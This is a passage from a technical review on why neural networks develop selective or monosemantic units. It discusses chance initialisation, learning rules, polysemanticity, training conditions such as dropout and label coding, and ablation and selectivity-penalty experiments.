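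Evenly spread activations would almost never produce a B-sel near 0.5, so the most selective untrained unit needs another explanation. Every word in Martin's task switches on the same number of input units, so a unit can prefer one word only because of its weights. Large weights make a unit's total input vary widely between words, and the sigmoid function then flattens most of the differences. If the total is −5 or lower for 29 words and 0 for the thirtieth, the activations are below 0.01 for the 29 and 0.5 for the thirtieth, so the B-sel is about 0.49. Small weights keep the totals close together, which makes large gaps between activations much less likely. This would explain why the networks with larger starting weights had more word units.

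### How a simple learning rule can amplify chance preferences

Neuroscientists now often call neurons like the one that responded to Jennifer Aniston "concept cells". Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2021), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, argue that such cells are likely to appear whenever neurons have enough inputs. Part of their argument is about random weights and part is about learning.

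In their model, a layer of units receives L stimuli, one at a time. Each stimulus is a list of n random numbers between −1 and 1, and each unit starts with n random weights from the same range. A unit fires if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If p is the probability that it fires for any one stimulus, the probability that it fires for exactly one of the L stimuli is

Lp(1 − p)ᴸ⁻¹.

The proportion of units that fire for exactly one stimulus is highest when p = 1/L, so that a unit fires for one stimulus on average. For large L, this maximum is 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Another 37 per cent of units then fire for none, and the remaining 26 per cent fire for two or more. The number of inputs does not affect the maximum.

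Most thresholds produce much less selectivity than the best one, which is about 1.35 on the model's scale with 100 stimuli. At a threshold of 1, the average unit fires for about four stimuli, and only 6 per cent of units fire for exactly one.

The learning rule changes this dramatically. It has no task and no loss to reduce. A unit's weights change only when it fires, according to

dw/dt = αy(β²s − vw),

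where s is the stimulus, v is the unit's weighted sum, y is the amount by which v exceeds the threshold, and α and β are constants. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards the stimulus, and the second stops them from growing without limit. If α is large enough, the weights soon point along a single stimulus, usually the first one that made the unit fire.

Whether the unit then ignores everything else depends on how much the other stimuli overlap with its own. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, explain why random stimuli with many dimensions hardly overlap. For two random vectors x and y of length 1,

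P(|x · y| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

With 100 dimensions, fewer than one pair in 100,000 has an overlap of 0.5 or more. Gorban and Tyukin also describe theorems showing that a weighted sum and a threshold, the operation a single unit performs, can separate each point from all the others even in an exponentially large random set.

As a result, selectivity rises steeply with the number of inputs. If β is set so that each unit has a 95 per cent chance of continuing to fire for its own stimulus, the formula from Calvo Tapia and colleagues implies that, for 400 stimuli, almost no units are selective after learning with ten inputs each, about 40 per cent are with 15, nearly 90 per cent with 20 and over 99 per cent with 30. Their simulations followed a similar curve. In one, with 30 inputs per unit, a typical unit went from firing for dozens of stimuli to firing for one.

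These units respond to single stimuli rather than concepts. With 30 inputs, a unit would also fire for another stimulus of average length if the overlap were above about 0.86, so it responds only to its own stimulus and close copies of it. In a demonstration with 48 sound waves, covering 12 musical notes at different phases, units in the first layer learned individual waves but couldn't learn whole notes, because two waves with the same pitch and opposite phases cancel out.

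Calvo Tapia and colleagues therefore added a second layer that received several of the first layer's responses at overlapping times. Its units learned to respond to a note at any phase. In this model, timing determines which waves are grouped into a concept. The number of inputs a concept unit needs grows with the cube of the number of stimuli it combines.

They describe the conditions for concept cells as fundamental and largely independent of the model's details, which seems too strong. The model assumes independent random stimuli, presented one at a time to a very large layer whose units don't influence one another. It also assumes a learning rule that moves a unit's weights towards whatever makes it fire, whereas ordinary training moves weights to reduce the loss. Having many inputs is not enough in ordinary networks, since units in AlexNet's last hidden layer have thousands of inputs,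 yet none of those that Gale and colleagues examined was localist.

Chance also plays a smaller role in the model than it first appears to. Random weights and the order of presentation determine which stimulus a unit prefers, but the learning rule makes nearly every unit prefer just one. The learning rule is therefore a pressure towards selective units, even though no task benefits from them.

### When two features land on the same unit

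Chance can also make a unit less selective. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that units can come to represent several unrelated features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random starting weights.

An earlier report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism using a small autoencoder much like the one studied by Elhage and colleagues. It has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. The hidden units are linear, so their activations can be negative, and only the output has a ReLU. Training presents one feature at a time and adds an L1 penalty on the hidden units' activations. If wᵢ is the list of weights from feature i to the hidden units, the loss is

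Σᵢ[(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λΣₖ|wᵢₖ|].

The first term is smallest when the network reproduces each feature at full strength. The second penalises interference between features, and the third is the L1 penalty, whose strength is λ.

Without the L1 penalty, the network could rotate its code freely and spread a feature over every unit. With the penalty, the loss is lower when the feature uses one unit. A feature with a weight of 1 on a single unit adds λ to the loss, while the same feature spread over four units with weights of 0.5 adds 2λ.

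Training reaches the one-unit solution through a competition among each feature's weights. Leaving out interference and constant factors, the size of a weight changes at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ| − λ.

Larger weights receive a stronger push upwards, but the downward push is the same for all, so weights above λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and weights below it shrink. For example, if λ is 0.001 and |wᵢ|² is 0.9, the threshold is 0.01, so a weight of 0.02 grows and a weight of 0.005 shrinks towards zero. As the smaller weights disappear, |wᵢ|² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left. This takes a training time of around 1/λ. The surviving weight is usually the one that happened to start out largest.

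Two features collide if their largest weights belong to the same unit. This hardly matters early in training, because each feature is still spread over many units and interference is weak, but it matters once each feature has only a few weights left. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the unit stops representing at least one of them. If the weights have opposite signs, the unit can keep representing both features, for example with an activation of 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes.

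The expected number of shared units follows from counting pairs. Two features have a probability of 1/m of starting with their largest weight on the same unit. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

Half of these should involve opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) shared units.

Counting pairs is only approximate when m is close to n, because three or more features can collide and the losers have to go somewhere else. But a second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Each unit has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so the layer has 2m places. If the n features end up in random places, the expected number of units with both places filled is

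m × n/(2m) × (n − 1)/(2m − 1) = n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)),

which is again about n²/(4m). The table applies both calculations to 256 features.

| Hidden units | Expected collisions at the start | Expected units shared by two features | Features without a unit of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 64 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The number of polysemantic units followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

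Making every unit exclusive by adding units therefore requires a very wide layer. For 10,000 features, the layer would need about 25 million units before the expected number of shared units fell to one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly requires at least n² units for n features in its proof about sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks trained to separate the features in another model's activations. With that many units, random starting weights almost certainly give each feature its own unit, which training can then strengthen.

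*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests a remedy that takes less compute, which is to duplicate a shared unit, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy and continue training. The copies might then take one feature each, but this is only a proposal.

### Why concentrated features do not guarantee exclusive units

In this model, the L1 penalty concentrates each feature on one unit, but two features can still share a unit. The features for dogs and aeroplanes each add λ to the loss, whether they have separate units or share one with opposite signs. Since both arrangements have the same loss, the starting weights determine which one the network learns. A sparsity penalty can therefore remove distributed codes without producing only grandmother-cell-like units. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the units can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

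This does not contradict the theorem of Whittington and colleagues that penalising activity makes each unit represent at most one category. Their theorem requires nonnegative activations, so a unit cannot use one sign for dogs and the other for aeroplanes. ReLU activations are also nonnegative, so the model above, whose units use both signs, is a poor guide to hidden layers with ReLU units.

The training data also make sharing unusually safe, because two features never appear together, so they cannot cancel out. Unrelated features sometimes do appear together in realistic data, but probably so rarely that incidental sharing could still survive. Shi and colleagues write that Lecomte and colleagues observed the mechanism in trained models as well as in simplified settings.

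### What chance cannot explain

The best evidence against chance as a complete explanation comes from the letter units that Bowers and colleagues reported in 2014. Martin calculated how likely such a unit is to arise by chance, assuming that all orderings of the words by activation are equally likely. In a vocabulary of 30 words, each letter appears in three. The probability that a given letter's three words all come at the top or all at the bottom is

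2 × (3/30) × (2/29) × (1/28) ≈ 0.0005.

In a vocabulary of 300, each letter appears in about 30 words, and the probability falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴¹. Martin concludes that the original networks learned their letter units in response to the task and did not acquire them by chance. His own networks had almost no letter units with the 300-word vocabulary, as expected from the calculation.

The conclusion is probably right, but the calculation needs two corrections. First, it gives the probability for one particular letter, but Martin applies it to any letter and concludes that a letter unit should appear by chance about once in ten networks trained on single words from the small vocabulary. Because there are 30 letters, the same assumption implies about three letter units per 200-unit network.

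The second, more serious problem is that the orderings are not equally likely. Words with the same letter share input units, so even random weights tend to give them similar activations. This may partly explain why Martin's trained networks had 22 to 31 letter units, instead of three, with the small vocabulary.

A more realistic baseline treats a unit's total input as the sum of one random amount for each of a word's three letters. If these amounts are independent and follow a bell curve, roughly one untrained unit in 100,000 would separate the words containing some letter from the rest of the 1,000 possible words. A sample of 300 words is easier to separate, but even if that made letter units 100 times as common, a network of 200 units would have only 0.2 on average. The 2014 networks that learned lists of five words had 28, and those units also had to pass the much stricter cut-off of 0.5.

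A more direct comparison in the same study doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. If starting weights alone had produced the selective units, the networks trained on single words should have had about as many as those trained on lists, but they had almost none.

Starting weights may still have determined which unit came to represent which letter, much as they determine which unit comes to represent each feature in the autoencoder.

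## Which data, labels, layer widths and training noise produce selective units

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) compared small networks that process one item at a time and differ in only one training condition. Such comparisons can show what, besides learning lists, produces selective units. The researchers generated the data themselves so that they could change one property and keep the rest fixed.

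Each input was a string of 500 bits, and the standard dataset had 500 inputs in ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, which were all ones in its members. A random third of the other 450 positions were also ones. Each network had one hidden layer of sigmoid units and had to output a 50-bit pattern for each class, with 25 ones. All the networks learned this perfectly.

The researchers counted a unit as selective if its B-sel was above 0.05, whether it switched on or off for a class. This cut-off is a tenth of the one used in the 2014 study of word lists. The two units they illustrate have gaps of 0.12 and 0.2. Many of the selective units are therefore much weaker candidates for grandmother cells than the unit for "gus". Usually between 0 and 10 per cent of the hidden units met the cut-off.

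Starting weights cannot explain these units. With random weights, the difference between a class's average input to a unit and that of other classes is typically only about a tenth of what is needed to separate all 50 members of the class from the rest, even after accounting for the bits those members share. Training must have produced the separation, although the network never had to hold two items at once.

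### What the members of a class share

Selective units depended on the shared block. When the researchers changed some of the block's ones to zeros, at random for each input, the number of selective units fell, and it reached zero once they had corrupted about 40 per cent of the block.

The classes were still easy to tell apart at that point. Each member of a class had 30 ones left in its block, while an input from another class had about 17 there by chance and seldom more than 26. A unit that counted those ones could still have separated the class perfectly, though with a margin of about four ones instead of 24. The networks stopped developing selective units well before such units became impossible, which suggests that the units form when the data make them easy to learn, not because the task requires them.

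Other changes to the data fit this explanation. Selective units became much more common when only a ninth of the other positions were ones, which made any two members of a class more alike than any two inputs from different classes. They were also more common when each class had fewer examples. Gale and colleagues suggest that the shared block gives the network a shortcut, which is more efficient to learn when there are few examples.

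### Layer width

The number of selective units peaked in a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and their share of the layer peaked at 500. The peak in the count seems to have been shallow, since the curves fitted to the corruption results start at about 20 selective units for both widths, which is 4 per cent of the 500-unit layer and 2 per cent of the 1,000-unit layer. The peak also moved with the data, to 2,000 hidden units when the random bits were sparsest and to a narrower layer when there were 1,000 examples.

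Networks with ReLU units developed a slightly larger number of selective units than networks with sigmoid units, and the number peaked at a smaller layer width. The researchers attribute this to faster training, since every network trained for the same number of steps. That explanation seems to conflict with their statement that the number of selective units stopped changing once a network reached perfect accuracy.

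The capacity view does not explain the peak well. A shortage of units could keep the count low in narrow layers, but a layer of 500 units has ample room for ten classes. Gale and colleagues suggest that the count declines in wider layers because a network with so much spare capacity no longer needs selective units. Another possibility is that each unit in a wide layer has to change less for the network to learn the task, so fewer units move far from their random starting weights.

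Jermyn and colleagues found that wider layers had more monosemantic units, but their networks had to recover 512 separate features, so additional units had more features to represent. In their later work on AlexNet, Gale and colleagues acknowledged that network size might explain why small recurrent networks had localist units and large image networks did not. The 2018 peak makes that explanation more plausible, but results from a layer with ten artificial classes are weak evidence about a layer with a thousand real ones.

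### One output per class

Most classifiers use a one-hot output code, which has one output unit for each class. When Gale and colleagues tried this code, the number of selective units in the hidden layer fell sharply. They had avoided it in their standard set-up because they thought it might induce such units.

They argue that the network needs few selective hidden units when the output units are already selective. With a distributed output code, a hidden unit that identifies a class can help set all 50 outputs. With a one-hot code, it mainly helps one output, which can instead identify the class by adding up several less selective units. This is reasonable, but switching to the one-hot code also reduced the number of outputs from 50 to ten. Testing a code with 50 outputs, five for each class, would show whether the number of outputs or the type of code made the difference.

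Like the AlexNet results, this suggests that having to identify categories does not produce dedicated units by itself.

Gale and colleagues predicted from this result that the last hidden layer of a deep classifier was unlikely to contain selective units. The absence of localist units in AlexNet's last hidden layers is consistent with that prediction, but other results are not. In Martin's networks with four hidden layers, the last had the highest or tied for highest selectivity on all four measures, with mean informedness rising from 0.64 to 0.74. His iris networks, which presumably had one output per species, are a clearer exception. Two-thirds of their units separated a class perfectly, so a one-hot code does not prevent selective units when a class is easy enough to recognise.

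Larger image networks also become more selective with depth. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) describes an ImageNet-trained network whose first layers had no class-selective units. By the fifth convolutional layer, more than half of the units scored above 0.6 on the study's own index, meaning fewer than 40 of the 1,000 classes activated each one. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that the angles between class averages grow steadily with depth. Neither study changed the output code, so they show only that any suppression near the output is too weak to reverse the general trend.

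More recent theory examines the label code directly, but not single units. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analysed an idealised classifier whose last hidden activations can take any value. With one-hot labels and equally common classes, a strong enough penalty on the output biases makes the average activation vectors of different classes perpendicular. If activations could not be negative, each unit's average activation would then be above zero for at most one class, the opposite of the 2018 result. But this model allows negative activations, so each class's average may still be spread over every unit.

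### Dropout

Dropout is a common training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. Gale and colleagues found that it favoured selective units, but mainly at rates higher than the 20 to 50 per cent that people normally use. Dropout might be expected to have the opposite effect, because it discourages a network from relying on any one unit.

| Dropout rate | Networks trained | Mean number of selective units | Range |
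|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 0–125 |

The drop at 20 per cent is small, but with this many networks it is too large to be sampling error, so more noise does not always produce more selective units.

The researchers' explanation is that, at 20 per cent dropout, a distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a single selective unit is unaffected four times out of five. But the selective unit loses everything the remaining fifth of the time, so both codes lose 20 per cent on average. Any advantage must come from how the loss function weights small and large errors, or from having several selective units for the same class.

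Squared error favours the distributed code. The distributed code always loses 0.2 of a signal, which gives a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04, whereas the selective unit loses the whole signal a fifth of the time, which gives an average squared error of 0.2. The selective unit would do better if small losses were as bad as large ones, for example if an output counted as wrong whenever more than 10 per cent of its signal was missing.

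Duplicates are a better explanation. Suppose dropout switches off each unit with probability D and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. If an output adds up hidden activations hⱼ with weights rⱼ, dropout increases its expected squared error by

D/(1 − D) × Σⱼ rⱼ²hⱼ².

When k units contribute equally to an output of 1, dropout at rate D adds an error of D/((1 − D)k). At 20 per cent dropout, the added error is 0.25 with one unit and 0.025 with ten. Dropout therefore favours duplicate units, but they don't have to be selective.

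The same formula also gives a reason for selectivity, since silent units add no noise. In the earlier example of two categories with a linear output for each, changing the patterns from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) makes dropout add nearly 13 times as much error. With the overlapping patterns, each output needs large positive and negative weights whose contributions offset each other, and dropping one unit removes that offset. For units whose activity can't be negative, dropout therefore acts somewhat like the penalties on activity and weights in Whittington and colleagues' theory. The factor D/(1 − D) rises from 1 at 50 per cent dropout to 9 at 90 per cent, which fits the steep rise in the count.

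This calculation assumes linear outputs, whereas the 2018 networks had sigmoid outputs and distributed targets, so it shows only that such a pressure is possible. Duplicates also cannot be the full explanation. Seventy-four selective units for ten classes is about seven per class, and at 90 per cent dropout all seven would be off together in nearly half of the training steps, so less selective units must have carried much of the information.

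Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout discourages monosemantic codes because a network needs redundancy to recover the information it loses. But their monosemantic code has only one unit per input, so the argument does not apply to codes with duplicate selective units. They also trained deep image autoencoders with dropout rates of up to 80 per cent, and found that higher rates generally concentrated the variation in activity in fewer directions, a sign of redundancy. However, their measure stays the same if the code is rotated, so it cannot distinguish duplicate selective units from a redundant distributed code.

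There is some evidence that dropout has the opposite effect in deep networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites work in which dropout, batch normalisation and self-supervised training reduced selectivity without harming performance. Apparently nobody has repeated the 2018 dropout experiment in a deep network using a worst-case measure such as B-sel, so the disagreement could come from the measure, the depth or the dropout rate.

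### Arbitrary and systematic classes

A mapping from inputs to outputs is systematic if similar inputs have similar outputs, and arbitrary if they do not, as in matching faces to names. On the interference view, arbitrary mappings should produce more selective units. This view mostly concerns individual items, but Martha Farah and Marcie Wallace extended it to categories in 1992. They suggested that the arbitrary link between the sounds and meanings of words requires neurons selective for categories such as fruit.

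Ivan Vankov and Bowers tested the prediction in 2017, in experiments that Martin describes in detail. They first trained networks on a completely arbitrary task, mapping 500 random bit patterns to 500 other random patterns, and found no unit with a B-sel above 0.3. They then used 50 classes of ten items and varied how much items resembled one another within and between classes. Again no unit exceeded 0.3, so they found no effect of arbitrariness. However, selectivity could have changed considerably while staying below that cut-off.

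Their third experiment used 400 photographs of 40 people. When each photograph had its own random output pattern, no unit passed. When all ten photographs of a person shared one pattern, one network developed the 16 face units that Bowers reported, nine of them with a B-sel above 0.5. He asks whether the grouping or the images made the difference. Neither can be enough alone, because the images were the same in both conditions and the artificial classes in the second experiment produced no selective units. The 16 units covered only ten of the 40 people, and four of the units responded to the same person.

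Martin studied the question again using maximum informedness, which can detect much smaller changes. His first experiment used 500 artificial items in ten classes and one-hot outputs. He trained 1,080 networks, each with one hidden layer of ten to 500 units, and all learned the task perfectly.

| Resemblance within a class | Resemblance between classes | Mean informedness | Mean training time (passes through the data) |
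|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.81 | 306 |
| Medium | Low | 0.74 | 323 |
| High | Medium | 0.73 | 356 |
| High | High | 0.65 | 435 |
| Medium | Medium | 0.63 | 386 |
| Low | Low | 0.58 | 377 |

Selectivity was highest when members of a class resembled one another more than they resembled items in other classes, which was the opposite of the prediction. The same held for classes within a dataset. In his second experiment, Martin used ten classes that differed in how closely their members resembled one another, and the most uniform class was the preferred class of more than a quarter of all units. One network with nine working units classified every item correctly, although none of those units had class 2, 4, 5 or 7 as its preferred class.

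Much of the difference in selectivity between these datasets was probably there before training. As with words that share a letter, nearly identical members of a class activate any unit similarly, even with random weights. For the binary version of the data, a rough calculation gives an untrained sigmoid unit an informedness of about 0.7 in the first row of the table and 0.3 in the last. The results therefore do not necessarily mean that training favours selective units for systematic classes. This supports the by-product view, although training seems to have raised selectivity in both cases.

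Martin also tested handwritten digits, using networks with four hidden layers. Shuffling the labels among two, five or eight of the ten digits reduced mean informedness from 0.50 to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.29. Many of the smaller networks failed to learn the shuffled labels, but this cannot explain the whole drop, because the largest networks, which contained about three-quarters of the units, memorised even the most shuffled dataset perfectly.

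In the last experiment, Martin made classes more systematic by adding four pixels to the top edge of every image in a class, at a position unique to that class. A network could then identify the digit from this cue alone. Mean informedness was 0.52 with no cues, 0.57 with cues for two classes, 0.60 for five, 0.57 for eight and 0.55 for all ten. Martin has no explanation for the peak at five. Training time may have contributed, since networks with cues for all ten classes took half as long to train as those with cues for five, so their units had less time to become selective.

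Only 12 of the 30,231 units in that experiment separated a class perfectly, and the largest gap was 0.19. All 12 were selective for a class with a cue. A perfectly reliable cue made units somewhat more selective on average but produced almost no grandmother-cell-like units.

In Martin's first experiment, units were active for 83 per cent of items in the most systematic dataset and for 87 to 89 per cent in the arbitrary ones, so the codes for arbitrary data were less sparse. Martin nevertheless describes the results as broadly consistent with Plaut and McClelland's view that arbitrary tasks lead to sparser codes. His experiment with shuffled digits does fit that view, since the share of items for which units were active fell from 62 to 47 per cent as more labels were shuffled. But the units also became less class-selective, so a sparser code for arbitrary data need not contain more units dedicated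 to classes.

### Clusters without class labels

Selective units can also form when the outputs contain no classes. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a single number from 60 inputs. The data fell into 25 clusters, and the first 25 inputs identified each example's cluster. The number to be predicted depended on just one of the next 25 inputs, a different one for each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to learn the clusters from the inputs.

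The researchers called a unit specialised if its weights were almost entirely on the two inputs that mattered for one cluster. They then checked whether that cluster produced more than half of the unit's total squared activation across the clusters. The last column of the table combines the two figures.

| Type of unit | Active units (of 4,096) | Specialised | Specialised units that respond mainly to their cluster | Share of active units that meet both tests |
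|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU units compute two weighted sums, apply a nonlinear function to one, and multiply the result by the other, so one sum can act as a switch for the other. When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no units counted as specialised, so chance cannot explain these results. A shortage of units or a need to hold several items at once cannot explain them either.

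The interference view comes closest, if it includes interference between rules. A unit that is silent outside its cluster can apply that cluster's rule without disturbing the predictions for the other 24. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, such a network can learn from far fewer examples than methods that use one small set of input directions for all the data. However, the proof does not compare the network with an equally large one whose units respond to several clusters.

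Their test is also much looser than B-sel. If a unit gets half of its squared activation from one cluster, its squared activation for that cluster is about 24 times its average for the others, but it may still respond strongly to one or two of them.

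## Whether networks perform better or worse when selectivity is changed

If training favours selective units because they help a network perform its task, the network should do worse without them. Researchers have tested this by switching off selective units in trained networks and by changing the loss so that networks become more or less selective as they learn. Most of this work uses the class selectivity index, so it concerns moderately selective units more than grandmother-cell-like ones.

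### Switching off units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time from three networks, trained respectively to classify handwritten digits, small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and ImageNet photographs. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest.

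The researchers also found that batch normalisation, a common method that rescales each unit's activations during training, made units less class-selective and networks more robust to losing units. They suggested that highly class-selective units might be harmful. The batch normalisation result is weak evidence for this, because the method changes much else about training.

Average accuracy across all classes is also a poor way to detect the loss of a specialised unit. Suppose a network sorts scenes into 365 equally common classes. If removing a unit made the network fail on one entire class, overall accuracy would fall by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy on every class by one percentage point would seem nearly four times as important.

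Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a single unit changed accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms, and these two classes account for about half of the overall drop. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

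For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. The worst result among 365 classes will look bad even if the damage is random, so the researchers also rotated the layer's representation and removed random directions. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units did. Removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class but less to overall accuracy.

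This is good evidence that the network relied on particular units for particular classes, but it does not show that those units were class detectors. The bed unit was useful for several kinds of room. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be most harmed by removing a unit, based on the unit's selectivity for every class, and it was right 38 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but much lower than one would expect if each unit simply detected its preferred class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units mattered to most classes, some to specific classes and some to none.

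Zhou and colleagues add to the conflicting evidence on dropout. When they applied 50 per cent dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing a unit harmed performance on any one class much less than it did without dropout. Duplicate selective units could explain this, but the number of units that matched a recognisable concept also fell.

### What redundancy can hide

Removing a useful unit may not harm performance if other units carry the same information. Suppose five units respond to beds, and the network can recognise a bedroom with any three of them. The network would still recognise bedrooms after losing one of these units, but might not after losing all five.

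Morcos and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in digit networks trained with dropout to memorise random labels. Accuracy fell little until the share of units removed exceeded the dropout rate, then dropped quickly. The researchers think the networks had made just enough copies of their information to withstand dropout during training.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) showed that the sentiment unit described earlier affects what the network writes, although it had seemed dispensable. Fixing the unit's value at 1 or −1 made the network generate mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively. The table gives the accuracy of the sentiment classifiers from *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019), trained with and without the unit.

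| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

These findings are compatible, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the inputs to a separate classifier and retrained that classifier. They did not switch the unit off inside the language model. Their result therefore does not show whether the language model would predict the next character less well without the unit. That question is more relevant here, because the language model was trained only to predict.

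Removing units in groups partly avoids the problem of redundancy. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. However, they chose the units by how much removing them lowered accuracy, not by how selective they were. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study that did look at selectivity. That study confirmed that removing selective units one at a time had little effect, but its results for groups suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

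### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation has another limit, which is that the rest of the network developed alongside the unit being removed. The damage shows how far the finished network depends on that unit, but not whether the network could have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by adding selectivity to the loss:

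loss = cross-entropy − αμ.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. μ is the mean class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers so that wide layers do not dominate. The average excludes the output layer, which has to be class-selective. A positive α rewards selectivity, and a negative α penalises it.

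They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They also trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 20 copies with different random seeds. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Mean index without the penalty | Mean index with the penalty | Change in test accuracy |
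|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | up 2 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | down about 1 point |

Leavitt and Morcos conclude at one point that ResNet20 learned more than three times as much class selectivity as it needed for its best accuracy. But accuracy had already fallen slightly when selectivity was reduced to a third of its original level, so their other figure of 2.5 times is safer.

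Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18 and VGG16, even the smallest setting, α = 0.1, lowered accuracy. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25 per cent. ResNet20 lost 5 percentage points at α = 0.7.

Strong rewards also left many ResNet20 units permanently silent, which could have hurt accuracy by making the network smaller. To test this, the researchers switched to a "leaky" ReLU, which passes on a fraction of any negative input and so lets silent units recover. No unit stayed silent, but accuracy still collapsed. At α = 0.7, most ResNet20 units still responded to over 80 per cent of images, so their high scores did not come from responding to very few.

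The effects also depended on the depth of the layers. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. In the last three layers, the same penalty improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of settings, and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, though rewarding it there also lowered accuracy.

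### Whether the selectivity had only moved

A network could reduce the penalty by rotating its code, which would move class-selective signals into combinations of units without removing them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations but ignores rotation and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the code, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as it resembles another penalised one. At nearly every setting, it resembled the ordinary one less. This shows that the code changed in some other way, but not that it lost selectivity.

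In their other, more direct check, they searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest possible class selectivity index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not merely moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. There, the penalty may have moved much of the selectivity into such combinations, where the output layer could still use it.

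A network can also lower the index without any rotation, by adding a constant to a unit's activations. In the earlier example, a unit had a mean activation of 0.8 for buses and 0.1 for everything else. Adding 1 to all its activations reduces its index from 0.78 to 0.24, but the unit still separates buses from other images exactly as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 1. However, precision also fell, and adding a constant would not change precision, so this can't explain the whole reduction.

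A larger limitation is that these networks were not very selective to begin with. A unit with an index of 0.35 is about twice as active for its best class as for the others, and one with an index of 0.22 is about 1.6 times as active. In ResNet18, nearly every unit responded to nearly every image. The experiments show that networks can do without much of this mild preference, but they did not test the effect of removing grandmother cells.

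A few units could also be highly selective even though the average is low. The mean index would be 0.07, for example, if 7 per cent of units had an index of 1 and the rest had an index of zero. Under the strongest penalties the mean is 0.01, so at most about 1 per cent of units could have an index of 1, assuming layers of equal width.

### The first epochs of training

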